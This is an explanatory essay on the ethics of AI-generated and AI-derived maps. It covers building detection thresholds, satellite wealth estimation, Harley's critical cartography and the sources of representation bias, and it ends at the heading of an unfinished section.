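# The ethics of maps made with AI: bias, representation and authority

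## What is GeoAI, and how does it make a map?

A map is a selective picture of a place. Its author decides what the map is for, which things on the ground to include, how far to simplify them, and which symbols and names to use. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Envisioning generative artificial intelligence in cartography*, describe mapmaking as a series of linked design decisions, from the idea of the map and the preparation of data, through projection (the method for flattening the Earth's curved surface), symbols and lettering, to a check of the result. Two competent cartographers can make different maps from the same data without either being wrong.

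Geospatial artificial intelligence, or GeoAI, is the use of machine learning on geographic data. Song, Biljecki and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAI*, introduce recent work that maps urban heat, mosquito habitat and marine debris, along with models that forecast traffic and cyclones. The ethics of maps concerns a narrower use of GeoAI, producing maps or the data they show. Software now uses satellite images to find buildings and estimate how wealthy a village is, and it draws maps in response to typed requests.

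Cartographers and geographers worry that maps made with AI can be biased, that they can wrong the people they show or leave out, and that readers may trust them more than they should. These worries are separate, since bias doesn't always hurt anyone, and people who had reasons to stay hidden may be hurt even by an accurate map. Each is easier to judge if we know how GeoAI turns data into a map and which choices people still make along the way.

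### Automation in cartography since the 1980s

*Artificial intelligence studies in cartography* (Kang, Gao and Roth, 2024) traces the use of AI in mapmaking to the early 1980s, when researchers used it for vectorization, which turns the image of a map into points and lines that a computer can edit. Into the 1990s, they built expert systems, programs that follow rules supplied by specialists, for tasks such as map design and generalization (deciding what to drop or simplify as a map gets smaller). Decision trees and early neural networks came to cartography in the 1990s. With these, programmers no longer had to write every rule, because the software could learn patterns from examples.

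Current GeoAI relies on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Of the 101 papers that Kang and colleagues reviewed, two date from 2017 and 34 from 2022. Generalization was the most common subject, with 29 papers.

Their review excludes research on extracting features from satellite images, on the grounds that it has little to do with design decisions. That limit is sensible for a review of map design, but much of the data in today's maps comes from that research. Many of the choices that shape a map are therefore now made before any cartographer sees the data.

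### Extraction: finding features in images

An extracted map shows features, such as buildings or roads, that a model has detected in satellite or aerial images. Google's building layer is a well-documented example. In *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) explain how they made the layer's first version, which covered Africa.

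They began with satellite images in which each pixel covers 50 cm of ground, and cut them into square tiles 300 metres on a side. People then outlined the buildings on about 100,000 tiles, producing roughly 1.75 million outlines, which serve as the labels. Most of the labelled tiles became the training data, the examples the model learns from, and the team held back the rest for testing.

Outlining buildings required a written policy. Labellers were to ignore small outbuildings, such as grain stores, in a family compound. Where a round thatched roof looked like a tree, they were to look for paths, clearings and shadows. Where they could not tell one house from the next, they marked the whole group as "dense buildings". Other mapmakers define buildings differently. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) uses Polish national data in which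 a building is generally a structure larger than 40 square metres, and temporary, small and garden structures do not count. A model will apply the definition it learned wherever someone uses it.

The detector is a neural network that gives each pixel a confidence score between 0 and 1 for belonging to a building. Someone then sets a threshold, and the software keeps the pixels above it, joins neighbouring ones into shapes, and converts the shapes into outlines. Each outline also gets a confidence score, so a publisher or user can apply a second threshold to whole buildings.

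An imaginary village of 100 buildings shows what a threshold does:

- At a threshold of 0.5, the model reports 110 buildings, of which 88 exist. Its *precision*, the share of reported features that are real, is 88 out of 110, or 80%. Its *recall*, the share of real features that it finds, is 88 out of 100, or 88%.
- At a threshold of 0.7, the model reports 70 buildings, of which 66 exist. Precision rises to 94% and recall falls to 66%.

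The model and the village are the same in both cases, but 22 real buildings are now missing from the map. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1 (their harmonic mean), which is convenient for ranking products but doesn't show whether a map's errors are missed buildings or false ones.

The last step, publication, involves more choices. The third version of Google Research's *Open Buildings* layer contains 1.8 billion detections across Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Google removed every detection that scored below 0.65. It also suggests higher local cut-offs for users who want 80% or 90% precision. Sirko and colleagues caution that the effect of these local cut-offs on recall is unknown. The images used to set them each centre on something that a detector had already flagged, so they can't be used to estimate how many buildings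 were missed.

Google also left out conflict zones and other sensitive areas to protect the people living there. A blank patch can therefore mean that there are no buildings, that no recent image was available, that the scores were low, or that Google decided not to map the area. Someone looking only at the outlines cannot tell which. Google advises anyone adding the buildings to OpenStreetMap, the world map that volunteers maintain, to have a person review them, with local knowledge where possible.

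Building layers also reuse one another's data. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) merged several existing datasets because none was complete, and added its own detections to reach 2.75 billion buildings. Its detector was trained on OpenStreetMap outlines that people had filtered by hand. Volunteers' decisions about what to draw therefore shape the global product both as data in the merged layer and as training examples for the detector.

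### Estimation: predicting what nobody measured

An estimated map shows values, such as wealth or population, that a model has predicted for places where nobody measured them. Wealth and population do not have visible outlines in a satellite image.

The data usually come from a survey. To map wealth, many researchers use the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme whose interviewers record what households own and what their homes are made of. Researchers combine the answers into an index and average it over each village or neighbourhood. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, did this with surveys from 34 African countries. They had to decide which possessions to count, and kept only those with few missing answers across the surveys. They mapped assets rather than income partly because public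 income data with locations attached are extremely scarce. The DHS locations are also slightly wrong, because the programme shifts each one by up to five kilometres to protect the people who answered.

Zheng and colleagues then matched each surveyed place with images from Landsat, a long-running series of Earth-observation satellites. They had already trained their model, Tempov, on three million pairs of unlabelled images, each pair showing one place in two seasons, so that it would learn to ignore seasonal change. Tempov turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises what is visible, and a final layer turns the embedding into a wealth score. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its scores are close to the survey's. Some teams start from ready-made embeddings instead, as in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale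 Poverty Mapping* (2025).

After fitting the model, Zheng and colleagues ran it over the whole continent in cells of 6 by 6 kilometres, including countries the survey data didn't cover. They chose the cell size and decided to grey out cells with one person per square kilometre or fewer.

A colour on such a map stands for a model's estimate of a survey index. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021), an earlier project of the same kind, states openly that its model learns to reconstruct a DHS-style index in places the survey did not reach. The map will therefore miss any aspect of poverty that the questionnaire misses.

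The usual measure of accuracy is R², the fraction of the variation in the measured values that the model accounts for. Tempov's map of Africa reached 0.63. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, reached 0.75, near the top of the published range, with a different model and a wealth index that runs from 0 to 100. They then calculated a range for each neighbourhood that would contain the true value 90% of the time. The median width of these ranges was 28.7 points. Centred on the average score, a range that wide runs from 18.1 (homes with basic floors and few durable goods) to 46.8 (homes with televisions and refrigerators). Sorting neighbourhoods by a poverty line of 20 points using the predictions alone wrongly placed 20% of the poor ones above the line and 13% of the others below it.

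The errors also lean in a particular direction. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, explain why. Training rewards a model for keeping its overall error small, and the safest way to do that is to hedge. Suppose an image shows a place with a true score of 80, but the model has met that score only once and has met scores around 70 thousands of times. It will pull its prediction towards 70. Across many places the result is roughly

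*predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m*,

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 and *m* is a constant. If *k* is 0.8 and *m* is 6 (figures chosen only for illustration), a village at 10 appears at 14 and a suburb at 60 appears at 54. A real gap of 50 points has become a gap of 40 on the map. Poor places look richer than they are, rich places look poorer, and a high R² does not rule this out.

### Generation: drawing a map on request

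A generated map is made by a generative model, the kind of AI that produces new text, images or code. The term "generated map" covers two processes that have little in common except that both start with a typed request.

One way to make a map with AI is to have an image model draw it directly. Most such systems use diffusion. During training, the model learns to remove noise that has been gradually added to pictures. It can then start from noise and a written description and produce a new picture. The output looks like a map because the training pictures included maps. Unless someone adds a separate source of geographic data, nothing in the process checks where a river runs. Kang and Wang warn of invented rivers and mountains, fictitious place names, and distorted distances. The user controls little beyond the wording of the request and whether to use the picture.

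In the other process, an agent makes the map. An agent is a language model that can plan a task, use software tools and respond to the results. If someone asks for a map of villages far from a clinic, an agent can look for data on villages and clinics, write and run code to measure the distances, and plot the results. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) describes two examples: LLM-Find, which downloads data from a predefined set of sources, and GIS Copilot, which works inside the free mapping program QGIS. The geometry in these maps comes from real datasets. According to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), the language model in such systems typically selects and orders the tools, while people still design the spatial algorithms inside them.

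Some designs restrict the model further. CartoAgent separates geographic data from visual style, so the model can change how a coastline looks without moving it. In a similar demonstration, Kang and Wang had the language model GPT-4o study a painting and then restyle an existing map in the painting's colours. The model still gave major and minor roads different colours, as a cartographer would.

Agents have become fairly dependable at set exercises. *GISclaw* (2026) lists success rates of about 80% for an early system in 2023, 86% on 110 tasks for GIS Copilot, and 97% on 70 tasks for a later system. Because the task sets differ, these figures do not show a trend. *NORA* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which even the best models had trouble with long chains of spatial reasoning. Models have improved quickly since then, so that result may be out of date.

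Completing the task is only part of making a good map, however. Unless the user specifies them, the agent also picks the dataset, the cut-off between "near" and "far", and the colours, which are decisions a cartographer used to make. A person still frames the request, can limit which sources the agent uses, and decides whether to check the result.

### Why the route matters

How a map was made suggests what may be wrong with it. The main danger with a picture from an image model is that it may show things that don't exist, such as an invented town. An estimated map has a plausible value in every cell, but the values may be distorted because they cluster too closely around the middle of the range. Extracted maps are usually expected to leave things out, but the evidence for this is more mixed.

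Older results fit the expectation. In *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017), recall was lower than precision in 11 of 15 countries, so the model missed real buildings more often than it reported false ones. Newer layers often err the other way. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (2026), Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues tested seven products against reference data from 135 study areas. Overture Maps had the highest F1 score of the three products that outline individual buildings. Its median recall was 0.926 and its median precision was 0.720, so false buildings were a more common error than missed ones.

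Some of the buildings counted as false may be real ones that went up after the reference data were collected. Balogun and colleagues found signs of this in one settlement layer, which agreed better with the reference data when they compared images from matching dates. They also discarded every outline smaller than 20 square metres before testing, so a very small one-room dwelling could not count as missed. False buildings are easier for a reader to catch than missing ones, because the reader can check an outline against the satellite image but has no reason to look where the map shows nothing.

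A layer's totals can be accurate even when its details are wrong. Among the three outline products, 3D-GloBFP came closest to the true total building area but was the worst at finding individual buildings. It may be good enough for estimating a city's exposure to earthquakes, but it is no use for delivering aid to a particular house. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026), a separate comparison, likewise found that no product was the most accurate on every measure.

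The routes also feed into one another. Population maps often use building layers as an input, and an agent may then draw a map from the population data. A house that scored 0.6 is left out of Google's published layer. Its residents can then be missing from a population estimate based on that layer, and from any map an agent draws from that estimate, even if the agent's code has no errors.

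## Why do cartographers hold that no map is neutral, and what does AI change?

A general rule removed the house that scored 0.6, and nobody at Google looked at that house and chose to leave it out. The people who set the rule were thinking about accuracy across whole continents. Historians of cartography studied omissions like this one long before GeoAI, mostly on paper maps, and many concluded that no map is neutral.

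*Critical Cartography*, by Wood and Krygier, gives the standard account of how cartographers came to hold that no map is neutral. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several scholars rejected the idea that mapmaking produces steadily better, value-free records of the environment. Their work became known as critical cartography, and its central figure was J. B. Harley, a geographer at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee.

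### Harley's two sets of rules

In *Deconstructing the Map* (1989), Harley argues against the view that the things on a map exist independently of the mapmaker, that only measurement can get them right, and that anyone can check the result. On this view, better instruments should give better maps.

Harley accepted that instruments had become more precise, but he argued that European mapmakers since the seventeenth century had followed two sets of rules at once. Cartographers set out the technical rules, for surveying and drawing, in treatises. The cultural rules came from the mapmaker's society and its ideas about religion, ethnicity, politics and class. Cartographers usually left these out when they wrote about their craft.

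One of his examples is a map of Paris that Jacques Gomboust, the king's engineer, surveyed in 1652. Gomboust drew churches and important mansions so that a reader could recognise them, but used the same small mark for ordinary houses. This followed a social rule rather than a geometric one, which Harley sums up as "the more powerful, the more prominent". Mapmakers applied it through the size of symbols, the thickness of lines and the height of lettering. They rarely did so on purpose, because in their society a castle mattered more than a peasant's house.

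The accuracy of the survey then makes the ranking more convincing. A reader who finds the streets in the right places has good reason to trust the map, and is likely to trust its ranking of buildings too. Harley writes that cartography tries to turn culture into nature, meaning that a social judgement comes to look like a feature of the ground. He thought that a plain scientific map conveys political authority just as much as an old one with a coat of arms at its head, through accuracy and austere design instead of decoration.

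Harley argued that even the makers of scientific maps select, simplify, classify and rank what they show, and that they do each of these things for a purpose. He expected cartographers to object that a highway map is bound to exaggerate roads but a properly scientific map would not. His example was North Carolina's official highway map, which Denis Wood and John Fels had analysed in 1986. The state distributed millions of copies, with a motorist's prayer and a welcome from the governor on the back.

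Harley also separated two kinds of power. *External* power belongs to the kings, churches and governments that commission and use maps. *Internal* power comes from the ordinary work of compiling a map, such as choosing categories and deciding what to drop. It affects what everyone else can know about a place, and Harley insisted that it needs no conscious intention. His argument can therefore extend fairly easily to software, which has no intentions of the ordinary kind.

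### What counts as a silence

Harley called the things a map leaves out its *silences*, and he thought they influence people as much as the things it shows. His main examples are in *Maps, Knowledge, and Power* (1988), reprinted in Henderson and Waterstone's *Geographic Thought* (2009). Surveyors working for English landowners in seventeenth-century Ireland sometimes left the cabins of the native Irish off otherwise accurate maps. Early town plans often omitted the alleys and courtyards of the poor. A 1751 map of Virginia gave the impression that Europeans had always lived there.

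Some silences on maps were deliberate. *Silenzi e segreti*, an Italian translation of another 1988 essay by Harley, describes the world map that the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci published in Peking in 1602. Ricci annotated the holy places of Christianity but not those of Islam, because he feared that Chinese readers would be less open to Christianity if they knew how divided the West was over religion.

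In the same essay Harley focuses on political silences and sets aside gaps that come from ignorance, missing data, error or the limits of scale, which he treats as technical. In GeoAI, an old image or a low confidence score can remove a building from an extracted map. These gaps are technical too, so his theory doesn't automatically cover them. It starts to apply when a technical gap has a social cause, for example if nobody paid for recent images of a district because nobody with money was interested in it. Anyone applying the theory has to show that cause in each case.

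### From criticism to ethics

Saying that maps are not neutral is different from saying what mapmakers should do about it. Harley evidently didn't think a map had to be neutral to be worth keeping, since the abstract of *Cartography, Ethics and Social Theory* (1990), the sequel to his 1989 essay, defends the published topographical map as a democratic and humanistic form of knowledge.

The journal *Cartographic Perspectives* held its first discussion of ethics in the same year. David DiBiase, then the journal's editor, looks back on it in *Practical Geospatial Ethics* (2025). The chief cartographer of the atlas publisher Rand McNally called copyright infringement the industry's greatest ethical problem. Two government employees worried about lawsuits and budget cuts. Sona Karentz Andrews, an academic, wanted students to ask how their choices as mapmakers influence other people's decisions.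 Patrick McHaffie, who summed up the discussion, found that its main theme was cartography's claim to truth.

Harley replied in 1991 by asking whether a cartographic ethics was possible. He thought it was, but not while the profession judged itself only by its own standards, which he called the "cartographers know best" fallacy. A map that is competently drawn and lettered can still be unjust. DiBiase, who accepts part of the blame for the fallacy, describes the dispute as one between "internalist" ethics, concerned with whether the cartographer followed good practice, and "externalist" ethics, concerned with how the map affects people outside the profession.

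Harley also noticed that cartographers were losing control of their material. More and more of them designed maps from data that others had collected and classified, and by the time they received it, it was often too late to question what it left out. He was writing about the databases of his day, before deep learning, but someone who downloads a building layer in 2026 is in much the same position.

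Mark Monmonier, a geographer at Syracuse University, made a more practical argument in the same issue of the journal. He criticized what he called the "one-map solution", in which an author presents only a single map of the data. Any set of data can produce many reasonable maps, depending on the scale, categories and symbols. A reader who gets only one can't tell whether the author had a hidden motive or was too lazy to try alternatives. Authors could once cite printing costs as an excuse, but computers were removing it. Monmonier wanted authors to offer several views of the same data, let readers explore it themselves, and disclose the trial maps that did not support their case. He also saw a danger in his proposal, since the software that produces many maps also helps a dishonest author find the most misleading one.

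AI strengthens both halves of that argument. An agent that has drawn one map of villages "far" from a clinic can easily redraw it using other definitions of "far", so there is less excuse for publishing a single version. But maps based on the same building layer all omit whatever that layer missed, so having several doesn't protect the reader from those omissions.

### Why selection is not always a wrong

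Critics objected early to Harley's use of theory. He built the 1989 essay on two French philosophers, Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault. Barbara Belyea argued in 1992 that he had misunderstood them. Harley concedes in the essay that their positions are partly incompatible, and in his notes he relies heavily on other scholars' introductions for Derrida's arguments. J. H. Andrews, a friend of Harley's, published a critical essay on his philosophy of maps in 1994, and the editor of Harley's collected essays later placed it at the front of the book.

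Other critics thought that Harley had not gone far enough. Denis Wood admired his aim but complained that he never stopped treating maps as representations of something. Matthew Edney wants scholars to criticise the ideal of cartography instead of maps. Times Higher Education's review of *Cartography* quotes him as saying that this ideal "depicts what mapping should be, not what it is".

These are disputes about what maps are, and nobody has to settle them in order to judge a particular map. For ethics, the bigger problem is that the slogan "no map is neutral" combines several claims that need different kinds of support:

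- Every map selects. This is true of any picture smaller than the world.
- Selection follows social rules. Harley's examples make this plausible, but it needs evidence each time. He writes that the makers of town plans "may have unconsciously ignored" the alleys of the poor. To show that they did, a historian would want to find equally narrow lanes in rich districts that the same mapmaker had drawn.
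- Selection favours the powerful. It often does, though a map of slums that a charity makes to raise money selects in the other direction.
- Selection deceives or wrongs someone. Nothing in the other claims establishes this.

If all maps are rhetorical, as Harley says, we can't judge a map's quality by whether it is rhetorical. Neutrality can also mean something more modest than he had in mind. A cartographer, like a judge, can try not to favour anyone while knowing that the attempt will partly fail. *A Letter from the Guest Editors* (Buckley and Case, 2025), which introduces a special issue on ethics in cartography, still lists neutrality among the profession's values, next to accuracy and the reduction of distortion. Others reject neutrality even as an aim. According to Hippocampus Magazine's review (2026), the Yale professor William Rankin argues in *Radical Cartography* that neutrality,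 objectivity, sharp classification and deference to data have served mapmaking badly.

### A test for wrongful selection

Four questions help to separate harmless selection from the kind that wrongs someone.

- **Who bears the error?** If leaving something out costs nobody anything, there is no victim. If an aid agency drives past a settlement because its map is blank there, the residents pay for a decision that someone else made.
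- **Was it avoidable?** This depends on what the mapmaker knew and could afford at the time. No choice of threshold removes every error from a building layer.
- **Did the mapmaker disclose it?** Monmonier's argument applies here. A warning in a technical appendix is of little use to someone who sees only the map.
- **Could the people affected contest it?** They would have to find out about the error, know whom to tell, and have some prospect of a correction.

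The question about who bears the error comes first because the others matter little without it. Asking it also fits the least demanding account of morality that DiBiase could find, which comes from the philosophers James and Stuart Rachels. Their account requires people to act on the best reasons and to give weight to the interests of everyone their actions affect. Publishing an unavoidable error without a warning may be a moral wrong, even though the error itself is not.

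North Carolina's highway map passes easily. It exaggerates roads, but readers can expect that from its title, and it is hard to name anyone it harms.

In 1991, Harley discussed maps of South Africa under apartheid, when the state created Black dormitory townships beside practically every White town. Small-scale maps showed only some of these townships, and gave them less prominent symbols. The study Harley cited attributed this more to negligence than to any attempt to deceive. It was still a wrong to the residents, even if no cartographer meant any harm. Their settlements were missing from the official picture of the country, and they had little chance of contesting this in a state that denied them the vote. The cartographers could have avoided the error, since they had managed to show the White towns next door.

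Google deliberately leaves conflict zones out of its building layer to protect the people who live there, and it announces this general policy. The omission can still harm them, because a relief planner may mistake the blank area for empty land, and residents may have no practical way to object. More detailed disclosure could also defeat the purpose, because a list of the places Google considers sensitive would be useful to the people Google is trying to keep away. The case for the omission depends on whether the protection is worth more to residents than being on the map, which they are best placed to judge.

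The test has a limit. It deals with errors and omissions, and an accurate map can also harm the people it shows.

### When a model learns the rules

Learned, unwritten rules don't set AI apart from earlier mapmaking. The cultural rules Harley described were mostly unwritten, and a seventeenth-century draughtsman could learn from other people's maps that churches deserve a drawing and houses a dot, much as a model learns from examples. And some of the rules behind GeoAI are written down, such as the instructions Google's labellers had about grain stores and thatched roofs.

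The larger change is to the technical rules. A historian can compare an old surveying treatise with the finished map, and whatever the treatise doesn't explain may come from a social rule. A neural network's rule for telling a roof from a tree is spread across a huge number of numerical settings, so its designers can't simply look it up, and a historian has no comparable text to check the map against.

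However, a learned rule is easier to test than a human mapmaker's. Harley had to infer the rules of mapmaking from surviving maps, and researchers cannot test Gomboust on a second city to see how many houses he leaves out. They can run a building detector over thousands of labelled tiles, compare its recall in rich and poor districts, and change the training data to see whether the gap closes. To do this, they need access to the model and reliable labels for the poor districts as well as the rich ones.

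AI also extends the reach of a single mapping rule. A draughtsman's habits affected the maps he drew, whereas a model that detects buildings applies its definition of a building across a continent, and later products inherit that definition. In *Posthuman Cartography* (2024), a theoretical account of AI in mapmaking, the geographers Yue Lin and Bo Zhao draw on earlier work on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). They warn that a model becomes a single point of failure when many applications depend on it.

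### AI as a co-producer of maps

Lin and Zhao think AI changes more than scale. With earlier mapping software, they argue, a cartographer made the main decisions and the machine carried them out fairly transparently. Generative AI makes decisions of its own, and often nobody can see how. They therefore propose treating AI as a co-producer of maps. The "posthuman" in their title refers to a body of thought that questions any sharp line between humans and everything else, including machines.

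Their method comes from actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that explains events by tracing the connections between everything involved. An "actor" is anything that affects the outcome, whether or not it has intentions. For example, a speed bump is an actor because drivers slow down for it.

Lin and Zhao name two nonhuman actors, training sets and AI models. The human actors are the workers who label data, the researchers who build models, the public who use them, and organisations such as technology companies and government agencies. Lin and Zhao also look at how these actors affect one another. Many people have influenced the result before a member of the public types a request. A company may hire labellers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where workers often count as self-employed and have no right to a minimum wage. Many labellers live in the United States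 and may know little about a border dispute elsewhere, yet a model learns from the names and lines they choose. Most of the researchers who build such models trained in computer science, not cartography.

This account improves on the idea of a lone, biased cartographer. It explains how a map can be skewed even though no one involved intended it, and it includes the badly paid workers whom discussions of AI tend to leave out. The evidence for it is thinner. Lin and Zhao acknowledge that there is little empirical research on AI in cartography, and they defend writing early by arguing that waiting for proof of harm can mean waiting too long, so their paper is best read as a list of places to look for bias.

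The step from "makes a difference" to "decides" is weaker. Lin and Zhao rely on the fact that people can't see inside these systems, but a system can be opaque without having agency. The weather is hard to predict, and nobody concludes that it makes choices. This becomes a practical problem for their remedy, *reflexivity*, the continuing examination of one's own biases, values and position. They prefer it to relying on professional codes of ethics alone, and they ask it of all participants in a network that includes training sets and models. A training set can't examine itself as a labeller or a company director can.

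### AI as a tool

The opposing view is that AI is a tool, and that the people who build and use it make the choices. Buckley and Case take roughly this position, though they don't argue for it at length. They describe AI as one of several tools that can make cartographers more efficient, warn that it may pick up bias from its training data, and call for a balance between automation and human judgement.

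Much of what happens in GeoAI supports the view that AI is a tool. People at Google wrote the labelling policy and set the cut-off at 0.65. Zheng and colleagues chose which household possessions would count towards wealth. In each case someone could have decided otherwise, and without such a person we couldn't ask whether an error was avoidable. The tool view also prevents a company from excusing itself by saying "the model did it", because the company has usually chosen the model, the data and when to release the result.

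But some features of a map are nobody's choice. Pettersson and colleagues showed that wealth models tend to make poor places look richer than they are. The teams who trained such models chose to minimise error. This bias was a side effect that they did not choose and that many may not have known about. The tool view can account for this case if it is amended to treat leaving a side effect in place as a choice once researchers have described it and published a way to correct it.

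AI agents are harder to class as tools because they make some of the choices themselves. When someone asks for a map of villages far from a clinic and gives no distance, the agent picks one, and 5 kilometres will produce a very different map from 15. Lin and Zhao's description holds up well here, since agents now handle more of the work than the systems the two were writing about. A reader can accept that description without treating the agent as something that can be at fault.

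Suppose the agent settles on 15 kilometres, so a health ministry passes over a village that is 12 kilometres from its nearest clinic. Tracing the network, as Lin and Zhao recommend, would show that the figure came from neither the ministry, whose official never mentioned a distance, nor the developer, who may never have thought about clinics. Someone who takes the tool view would point out that the official could have specified a distance, and that the developer could have made the agent ask for one, or at least print its assumption on the map.

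## How does bias get into a map that a machine makes?

The 15-kilometre cut-off is a single choice that anyone who knows about it can object to. Most bias in machine-made maps is harder to find because it builds up over several steps, each of which may look reasonable by itself.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors lean in one direction, so that they don't cancel out over many cases. In everyday speech, a biased map is an unfair one. A map can be biased in one sense but not the other. If a software fault moves every building three metres east, the map is statistically biased but probably not unfair to anyone. Suppose instead that a model estimates the population of city districts to within 2% and of rural districts to within 40%, with as many estimates too high as too low. The estimates have no statistical bias, but a rural clinic may get far too little vaccine, a risk that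 city clinics hardly face.

Representation bias is a systematic statistical error that arises when some places or groups are scarce or distorted in the data. Whether it is unfair depends on how people use the map and whom its errors harm.

### A settlement that is 40% missing

Imagine a town of 1,000 buildings, 900 of them in formal districts and 100 in an informal settlement. A model maps the town with these results, and for simplicity it reports no false buildings:

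| | Real buildings | Recall | Mapped buildings | Share of mapped buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal districts | 900 | 95% | 855 | 93.4% |
| Informal settlement | 100 | 60% | 60 | 6.6% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 91.5% | 915 | 100% |

The publisher can truthfully report an overall recall of 91.5% even though 40% of the settlement's buildings are missing from the map. If an aid agency divides $100,000 in proportion to the number of mapped buildings, the settlement gets about $6,600 instead of the $10,000 it would get with a complete map, and the formal districts get the difference of $3,400.

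The settlement loses money because the two recalls differ. A worse model that found 60% of the buildings everywhere would miss 400 of them, but the settlement would still get 10% of the aid. These figures are invented, but *Mapping the world population one building at a time* reports real gaps between countries, with recall ranging from 86% in Madagascar to 96% in India.

### Which places supply the examples

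A model learns from labelled examples, which people collect where it is practical. Sirko and colleagues had training images from across Africa, but these were concentrated in East and West Africa because of the data available to them. Phone records, which some researchers combine with satellite images, leave out people without phones. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) cites a study in Rwanda which found that phone users were much wealthier and better educated than the general population. Generative models may be similarly biased towards the places that dominate their training images.

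It is usually hard to tell how much this matters, because nobody has labels for the places that the collectors skipped. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel. They imitated six habits of field teams, such as staying near roads, avoiding steep or high ground, and skipping small parcels. For each habit, they drew 1,000 labelled parcels and trained a model to recognise the region's main crop. They then compared the model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, on the labelled parcels with its macro-F1 across the region.

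Favouring large parcels inflated the model's score the most, by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Goriška, Slovenia. Staying near roads made almost no difference in any of the five regions, and in Osnabrück, Germany, no sampling habit inflated the score by more than about 0.03. The researchers had picked regions where they expected large gaps, so 0.20 is closer to a bad case than a typical one. An unrepresentative sample inflates the score only if the model does worse in the places the sample left out.

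Bias may have entered a crop map in Kenya, where a team collected labels from the roadside with helmet-mounted cameras. The usual test gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, but the estimate fell to 0.61 after Zaytar and colleagues gave more weight to labels from under-sampled conditions. The lower estimate depends heavily on a small number of labels, and there is no complete record of Kenyan crops to check it against.

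### Who labels them, and as what

Labellers make more mistakes in some places than in others. Sirko and colleagues found that labellers often overlooked single buildings in mostly empty images, for example in parts of Sierra Leone and Mozambique. These omissions train the model to treat isolated houses as background, and in testing they count against the model when it correctly finds a house that the labeller missed.

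Developers often make a model concentrate on its hardest examples. Sirko and colleagues got better test results by giving those examples less weight, and they suspected that many of them were mislabelled. This was a sensible response to bad labels, but some hard examples are real houses that look unusual from above, and the model may learn less about those houses too.

Categories can exclude people even when every label is correct. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) scored Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions on an index of household assets built from the 2012 census. They labelled a division "poor" if it scored below a fixed cut-off. All 1,925 divisions labelled poor were rural, so a model trained on these labels has no examples of poor urban neighbourhoods to learn from, although Sri Lanka's cities also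 have poor people.

The choice of index also mattered. Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with official estimates of poverty based on household consumption. Of the 25 larger divisions that were poorest by consumption, 17 were also among the poorest 25 by the asset index. A programme meant for people with low consumption would therefore miss eight of those divisions even if the model reproduced the asset index perfectly.

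### Rewarding average accuracy

Training rewards a small overall error, so common kinds of place count for more than rare ones. Developers often choose between models by their overall scores, which has the same effect.

Suppose the engineers who mapped the imaginary town can make one of two improvements. Raising recall in the formal districts from 95% to 100% would find 45 more buildings and bring overall recall to 96%. Raising recall in the settlement from 60% to 95% would find 35 more and bring overall recall to 95%. A team that goes by overall recall will pick the first improvement, and the settlement's share of the aid will fall from 6.6% to 6.3%. The second would have raised that share to the correct 10%.

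Real models can show the same conflict. *GeoBS* (2025) scored how strongly models' performance depends on location, using satellite image classification as one of its tests. It included two foundation models for satellite images, CROMA and SatMAE. Fine-tuned CROMA was almost always more accurate than SatMAE, but it also had far more geographic bias. Foundation models as a group had less geographic bias than models built for a single task, so progress in general-purpose models may help reduce this bias, even if the most accurate model isn't the least biased.

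### One threshold for unlike places

A building detector's confidence scores do not mean the same thing everywhere. Google Research lists tiny buildings, buildings packed together without clear boundaries, and rural or desert buildings made of natural materials that blend into the ground as difficult cases for its detector. Many of these are poor people's homes, but the list also includes high-rises, whose roofs appear to shift with the satellite's viewing angle. If a mud-brick house tends to score 0.6 and a metal-roofed one 0.8, a cut-off of 0.65 will tend to remove mud-brick houses from the map and keep metal-roofed ones.

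The same Google score can correspond to different error rates in different places. In the *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's forum about adding buildings in part of Indonesia, a contributor looked up Google's suggested cut-offs for the area. A cut-off of 0.651 gave an estimated precision of 80%, and 0.752 gave 90%. So roughly one in five of the buildings that pass Google's general cut-off of 0.65 in that area would be false, and the proportion would differ elsewhere.

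Local cut-offs can even out precision, but they may make recall less even, because a difficult area needs a higher cut-off and so loses more real houses. Balogun and colleagues found that false detections are concentrated among the smallest outlines, so small houses are especially likely to be lost.

### Regions the model never saw

Many published maps cover places that supplied no training data. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which uses GeoAI itself, warns that models trained in well-documented cities often perform poorly in rural and informal areas. *The Critical Challenges of GeoAI* (Jain, 2026) makes the same point about using models in new regions. Neither source gives figures, but the Sri Lankan study does.

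Algama and colleagues trained their model on eight of the country's nine provinces and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each province. In Western Province, the model ranked 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in its own poorest quarter. In Northern Province, which the civil war had badly affected, the figure was 46%, compared with the 25% expected from picking divisions at random. A single national score would have hidden this gap. The researchers suggest that differences in livelihoods, infrastructure, phone coverage or the history of conflict might explain it, but they didn't test any of these.

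### Tests that flatter the score

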